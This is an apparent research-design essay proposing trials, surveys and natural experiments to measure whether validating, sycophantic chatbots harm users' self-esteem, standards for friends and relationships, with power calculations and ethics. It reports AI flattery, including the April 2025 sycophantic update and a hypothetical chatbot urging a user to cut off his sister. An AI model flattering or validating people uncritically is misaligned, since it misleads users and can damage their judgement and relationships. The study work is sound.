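To measure the ideal-actual gap, researchers would ask people to rate from 0 to 100 how good they are, how good they would like to be and how good the average person is in each of several areas of life. The Self-Attributes Questionnaire, an established scale, covers areas such as intellectual ability, social skills and looks. Looks would be a useful check because most conversations with chatbots aren't about them. If people's ratings of their looks rose as much as their ratings of their judgement, they might just be in a better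 mood.

On the Rosenberg scale, people rate how far they agree with ten statements about their general worth. Participants should complete it twice before the trial starts, a couple of weeks apart, because one set of answers might reflect an unusually bad week.

Researchers could test whether people's standards have risen by showing everyone the same message from a fictional friend, such as a sympathetic but slightly distracted reply to bad news, and asking how satisfying it would be. Survey researchers call this an anchoring vignette. Because the message stays the same, a lower rating six months later would suggest that people now expect more. Ratings of real friends can't show this, because the friends may have changed too.

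Participants would also nominate two people close to them. Every three months, those two would report how often they had seen the participant, how well the participant listened and whether he or she had apologised after a quarrel. This would address the biggest doubt about the three-week trial, which is whether people's relationships got worse or only seemed worse to them. However, isolated people may have nobody to nominate, and they are among those researchers worry about most. Ibrahim and colleagues measured closeness with the Inclusion of Other in the Self Scale, in which people choose from pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees.

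The choice of loneliness scale can change the conclusion, as it did in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* A new trial should therefore combine a direct question about emotional isolation with a broader measure of social connection. The shortest version of the widely used UCLA Loneliness Scale has three questions and only seven possible totals, so it would miss small changes in one person.

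Researchers usually measure reassurance-seeking with four questions from the Depressive Interpersonal Relationships Inventory. These cover reassurance from close friends and relatives, so researchers would need to write and test a second version about chatbots. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) includes questions on dependence, such as whether users feel an urge to use their companion more and more, and whether they could see themselves becoming restless if they weren't allowed to use it. Answers to the second question are predictions, which researchers could test by having users go two weeks without AI.

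Long-term studies need usage logs because people's reports of their own use can mislead. Two weeks after the ban ended in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had given up AI for the longer period reported using it much less than the comparison group did (by 0.43 standard deviations). But the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference in messages or time spent. Perhaps people who had just been paid to avoid AI liked to think they had changed, although some may have cut down on assistants other than ChatGPT.

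Testing whether it helps people to know how much their chatbot flatters them requires a separate random assignment. Half of the validating group could watch their chatbot praise ten stories that editors had rejected. This would show them roughly how much it flatters people, which a warning banner doesn't.

Asking people every month how good they think they are could change their answers, so all four groups would have to answer the same surveys on the same days.

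### How many people?

The number of people needed in each group depends mostly on the smallest effect worth finding. For a simple comparison of two groups of equal size:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The table assumes that 30% of participants drop out.

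| True effect (*d*) | Needed at the end, per group | Recruited, per group | Recruited, all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 | 560 | 2,240 |
| 0.15 | 700 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.11 | 1,300 | 1,850 | 7,400 |

Ibrahim and colleagues found an effect of 0.20 on satisfaction with social life and estimated, with less certainty, an effect of 0.11 on how people rated themselves compared with those close to them.

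I would plan for an effect of 0.15 rather than 0.20, because effects that researchers notice among many outcomes tend to shrink when someone repeats the study. If the true effect were 0.15, a trial with 390 people left in each group would detect it only about 56% of the time. Zhao and colleagues planned for an effect of 0.3 and found one of 0.10 on loneliness, which they could still detect partly because they had measured everyone repeatedly.

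The *d* of 0.20 also depends on repeated measurement. Ibrahim and colleagues divided the difference between the groups by the spread of people's averages over several weeks, which vary less than single answers. A trial that asked about satisfaction only once, at the end, would probably find a smaller *d* even if the chatbot had the same effect.

Testing the validating chatbot against each of the other three groups makes a false positive more likely, and a standard correction for this raises the number of people needed per group from 390 to about 520. Finding out whether self-esteem changes the effect takes many more people. Suppose validation has an effect of 0.30 on people with below-average self-esteem and 0.10 on everyone else. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need about 1,570 people per group at the end of the study, four times as many as for an overall effect of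 0.20.

Accounting for people's starting scores reduces the number of participants a trial needs. If starting and final scores correlate at .5, the trial needs about a quarter fewer.

A dropout rate of 30% may be optimistic for a whole year, since Ibrahim and colleagues lost about 16% of their chatbot users in three weeks. Recruiting more people won't prevent bias if different kinds of people leave each group. If people with fragile confidence abandon the candid chatbot, the results from those who remain will make candour look harmless. The researchers should keep surveying people who stop using their chatbot, and count them in their original group.

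### Following people who already use chatbots

Researchers would have to follow existing users to learn what happens to people who choose a flattering chatbot for themselves and use it for three hours a night, because a trial can't show this. They could survey 2,000 of these users every month for a year, with permission to analyse their conversations. They could then use Feng's random-intercept method to test whether a month of unusually heavy validation comes before or after a fall in confidence.

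Monthly surveys would improve on Feng's six-monthly ones, because nobody knows how quickly validation might affect people. With twelve surveys, researchers could compare results over one, three and six months.

Following existing users would have the same limits as in the studies of selfie editing. A break-up could still affect both chatbot use and confidence, and the surveys would miss any lasting change that happened before the first one. The amount of validation also depends on what users say, since someone with a cruel boss will give a chatbot more feelings to validate than someone with a kind one. This method is therefore best for finding out who uses validating chatbots heavily and when, while the trial is better evidence of the chatbots' effects on them.

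### Natural experiments

Sometimes a company or government changes what people can use, and researchers can study the result without assigning anyone to anything. The usual method compares the change among those affected with the change among similar people who weren't:

effect = (after − before, affected) − (after − before, unaffected)

Suppose teenagers' satisfaction with their faces rises from 4.0 to 4.3 in countries that restrict beauty filters and from 4.1 to 4.2 elsewhere. The estimated effect of the restrictions is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 points. This estimate is right only if, without the restrictions, satisfaction would have changed by the same amount in both groups of countries.

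Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied this method to Replika. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, they compared the language of nearly 2,000 Reddit users in the year before and the year after each user first mentioned the app. They also matched these users with similar people. The results were mixed, but users expressed more grief after they took up the app. However, bereavement is an obvious reason to start using Replika, and matching people on their earlier posts can't fully correct for a death that happened the week before they started.

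A sudden change that users don't choose makes a better test. OpenAI's sycophantic update in April 2025 was such a change, but the company began withdrawing it within days, too soon for anyone's standards to rise. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the replacement as a natural experiment, but covers only the first 48 hours.

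The switch from GPT-4o to a new model is a poor test of what happens when people lose constant validation. Users complained that the new model was cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) points out that no published study had measured whether such claims were true, and it concludes that empathy had not changed. OpenAI also temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, so the people most attached to it could get it back. Even if it hadn't, users might have grieved for a familiar chatbot that had never flattered them. According to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), users felt they had lost a unique individual, and one compared using the new model to meeting a new person.

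Researchers could also use age limits to compare people just under 18 with people just over it, since the two groups are much alike. Character.AI ended open-ended conversations for under-18s on 25 November 2025. However, *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that young people can easily sign up with a false age, which would make the two groups' use more similar than the rule suggests. Age checks also change who stays. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, one user, afraid of hackers, left a platform that had asked to verify their face.

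ChatGPT has a more promising cut-off. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) describes ChatGPT for Teens, a restricted version that OpenAI began to introduce on 18 August 2026. Software estimates users' ages and moves those estimated to be under 18 to this version. Two 18-year-olds with almost the same estimate could end up in different versions, more or less by luck. Only OpenAI has those estimates, though. The restricted version also has quiet hours, a study mode and notifications to parents, so a difference in wellbeing could come from better sleep.

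Limits on filters could test the other half of the comparison, whether filters themselves do lasting harm:

- **TikTok, from late 2024.** The company said it would stop under-18s from using beauty effects that are hard to detect, such as softer skin and thinner faces, while still allowing animal ears, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. It planned to start in Europe, so teenagers elsewhere could serve as a comparison group for a while.
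- **Meta, January 2025.** Instagram's owner removed all effects made by outsiders on 14 January but kept its own, as Meta (2024) had announced. More than two million filters disappeared, according to Miller, in *Instagram has announced it will be removing beauty filters*.
- **Meta, from 2026.** In a settlement with US states, Meta agreed to block filters for minors that imitate cosmetic procedures or heavy make-up. State officials still have to tell the company where to draw the line, NPR's *When a teen posts a selfie, how much filter is 'too much'* (2026) reports.

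Meta's removal of filters in 2025 affected the most people but is the hardest to learn from, because it happened everywhere at once and anyone who missed their favourite filter could open TikTok or Snapchat. Researchers would need people who had answered surveys before and after that January, including questions about which filters they used. If heavy users of the lost filters became happier with their faces and nobody else did, that would be good evidence of harm. If nothing changed, the heavy users might have moved to another app.

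### Trials under way

The largest registered trial is French. In *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) planned to ask half of 10,000 people to have a personal conversation with an AI every day for 28 days, and the other half to carry on as usual. They also planned to measure loneliness, satisfaction with friends and family, and how often people ate alone. If 20% dropped out, the trial could still detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations.

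That figure is for the effect of being asked to talk to an AI, which may be much smaller than the effect of doing it. If 60% of one group and 20% of the other had regular personal conversations, a true effect of 0.20 would show up as 0.08. The researchers also never see the conversations, which protects people's privacy but means the trial can't show whether validation caused any effect it finds.

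The six-month trial is for older people in rural Jiangsu, in eastern China. *AI companion and the mental health of the elderly* (Huang, Qie and Sun, 2025) describes a plan to give an AI companion to about 200 people and compare them with 200 others until the end of June 2026. The researchers assign whole villages so they can also see whether the companion affects neighbours who don't have one. This makes the results less precise, because people in the same village resemble each other. With 20 participants per village and a modest correlation within villages (.05), 400 people would provide about as much information as 205 unrelated people.

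In *Guiding Adolescents' Appropriate Use of AI for Emotional Support*, a trial in Hong Kong, Chen, Hu and Liu (2026) plan to teach 300 students how to use AI for emotional support and compare them with 200 others. The trial runs until December 2027 and will track grades as well as feelings. Its registration lists only four classes, so one unusually good teacher could account for a difference between the groups. In another registered trial, the *Therapy and Tech Study*, some of the 204 participants will be asked to use a chatbot alongside their ordinary therapy.

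*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* varies how often an AI agrees with people who are wrong. Participants answer 40 multiple-choice questions and rate the AI's responses, so the study measures whether people like agreement but doesn't measure how months of it affect them.

### Ethics, teenagers and company records

A year-long trial of a chatbot that may harm people is easier to justify if the chatbot validates them no more than the ones they already use, and if they know from the start that the trial compares different chatbot styles. Researchers should exclude people with a history of psychosis, mania or suicidal crises, and every version should drop its assigned style when someone mentions self-harm or seems delusional. An independent committee should review the results as they come in and be able to stop the trial.

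Participants will talk about people who haven't consented to the study. If Ravi's chatbot encourages him to cut off his sister, it harms her too. Researchers could reduce this risk by making every version of the chatbot suggest a pause before an irreversible decision, although that would make the validating version less realistic. Conversations also contain other people's secrets, so software should count things such as requests for reassurance and then delete the text.

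Researchers should not assign a 14-year-old to months of flattery, but they could give some teenagers a more candid chatbot than the one they already use and let the others keep theirs. The comparison would be much the same, and the only change would be one that researchers expect to help. Some teenagers might welcome it. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes a study of more than 300 Reddit posts in which young users worried that their attachment was becoming unhealthy. But parents would normally have to consent, so the trial would tend to miss teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents.

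Funding exists for such work. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered $5 million for research on 13- to 17-year-olds, with up to $1 million per project. The company was due to choose the recipients by 13 November 2026 and wants a progress report in early 2027. Paying 2,240 adults $12 an hour for ten hours of surveys, plus $80 each for two weeks without AI, would cost about $450,000, less than half of the largest grant.

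OpenAI promises to judge proposals partly on whether their findings would be trustworthy even if they were bad for AI companies. But it may also favour research on ChatGPT, considers how well a project complements its own research, and doesn't require anyone to publish. Independent funders would make an unwelcome result more likely to be published. Demand for funding is high, since an earlier $2 million programme, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), attracted more than 1,000 applications.

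Access to company records may help researchers more than funding would. Companies already test new versions on a random share of their users, as OpenAI did before the April 2025 update. If a company kept a small random share of users on a more candid version for a year, and outside researchers surveyed volunteers from that group and from the remaining users, they could carry out most of the proposed trial at little extra cost.

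This is also the only realistic way to study rare harms. If validation raised the number of people who develop psychosis in a year from 2 to 3 in 10,000, a study would need about 390,000 people in each group to detect the change. No university could recruit that many, but they would be a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Researchers would still need to link chatbot accounts to medical records to learn who had become ill, and many users would reasonably refuse.

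### What each result would mean

Before the trial starts, the researchers should publish which results would support which conclusions, and name one or two main outcomes. Otherwise almost any result could seem to fit the comparison with filters.

| Result | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| Validated people's self-ratings rise, then return to their starting level after withdrawal and criticism | The boost is temporary and the filter forecast is wrong about self-image |
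| Their self-ratings fall below their starting level and below those of all the other groups | Validation makes people think less of their unvalidated selves, as filter research predicts |
| Their self-ratings stay high after criticism, but their work is no better | Validation makes people harder to correct, which filter research doesn't predict |
| They rate the imaginary friend's reply lower, and their real friends report no change | Their standard for other people has risen |
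| They are less satisfied with their friends, and the friends report worse treatment | The relationships themselves have suffered |
| The validating and candid groups are both less satisfied with their friends than the neutral group | Warmth matters more than approval |
| All three chatbot groups differ from people with no assigned chatbot, but not from each other | Confiding in a chatbot has an effect, whatever its style |
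| Criticism sends people back for reassurance, and they become less secure over the months | Insecurity and validation reinforce each other |
| Validated people use the chatbot more but become no less secure | They have formed a habit, not a reinforcing cycle |
| The harm is greatest among people who began with high self-esteem | The British make-up result carries over to chatbots |
| The harm is greatest among people who began with low self-esteem | Research on inflated praise is the better guide |
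| People who saw the chatbot praise rejected stories are affected as much as those who didn't | Knowing how much it flatters gives little protection |
| No differences, with 390 people left in each group | Average effects above about 0.14 are unlikely in adults, but rare harms remain possible |
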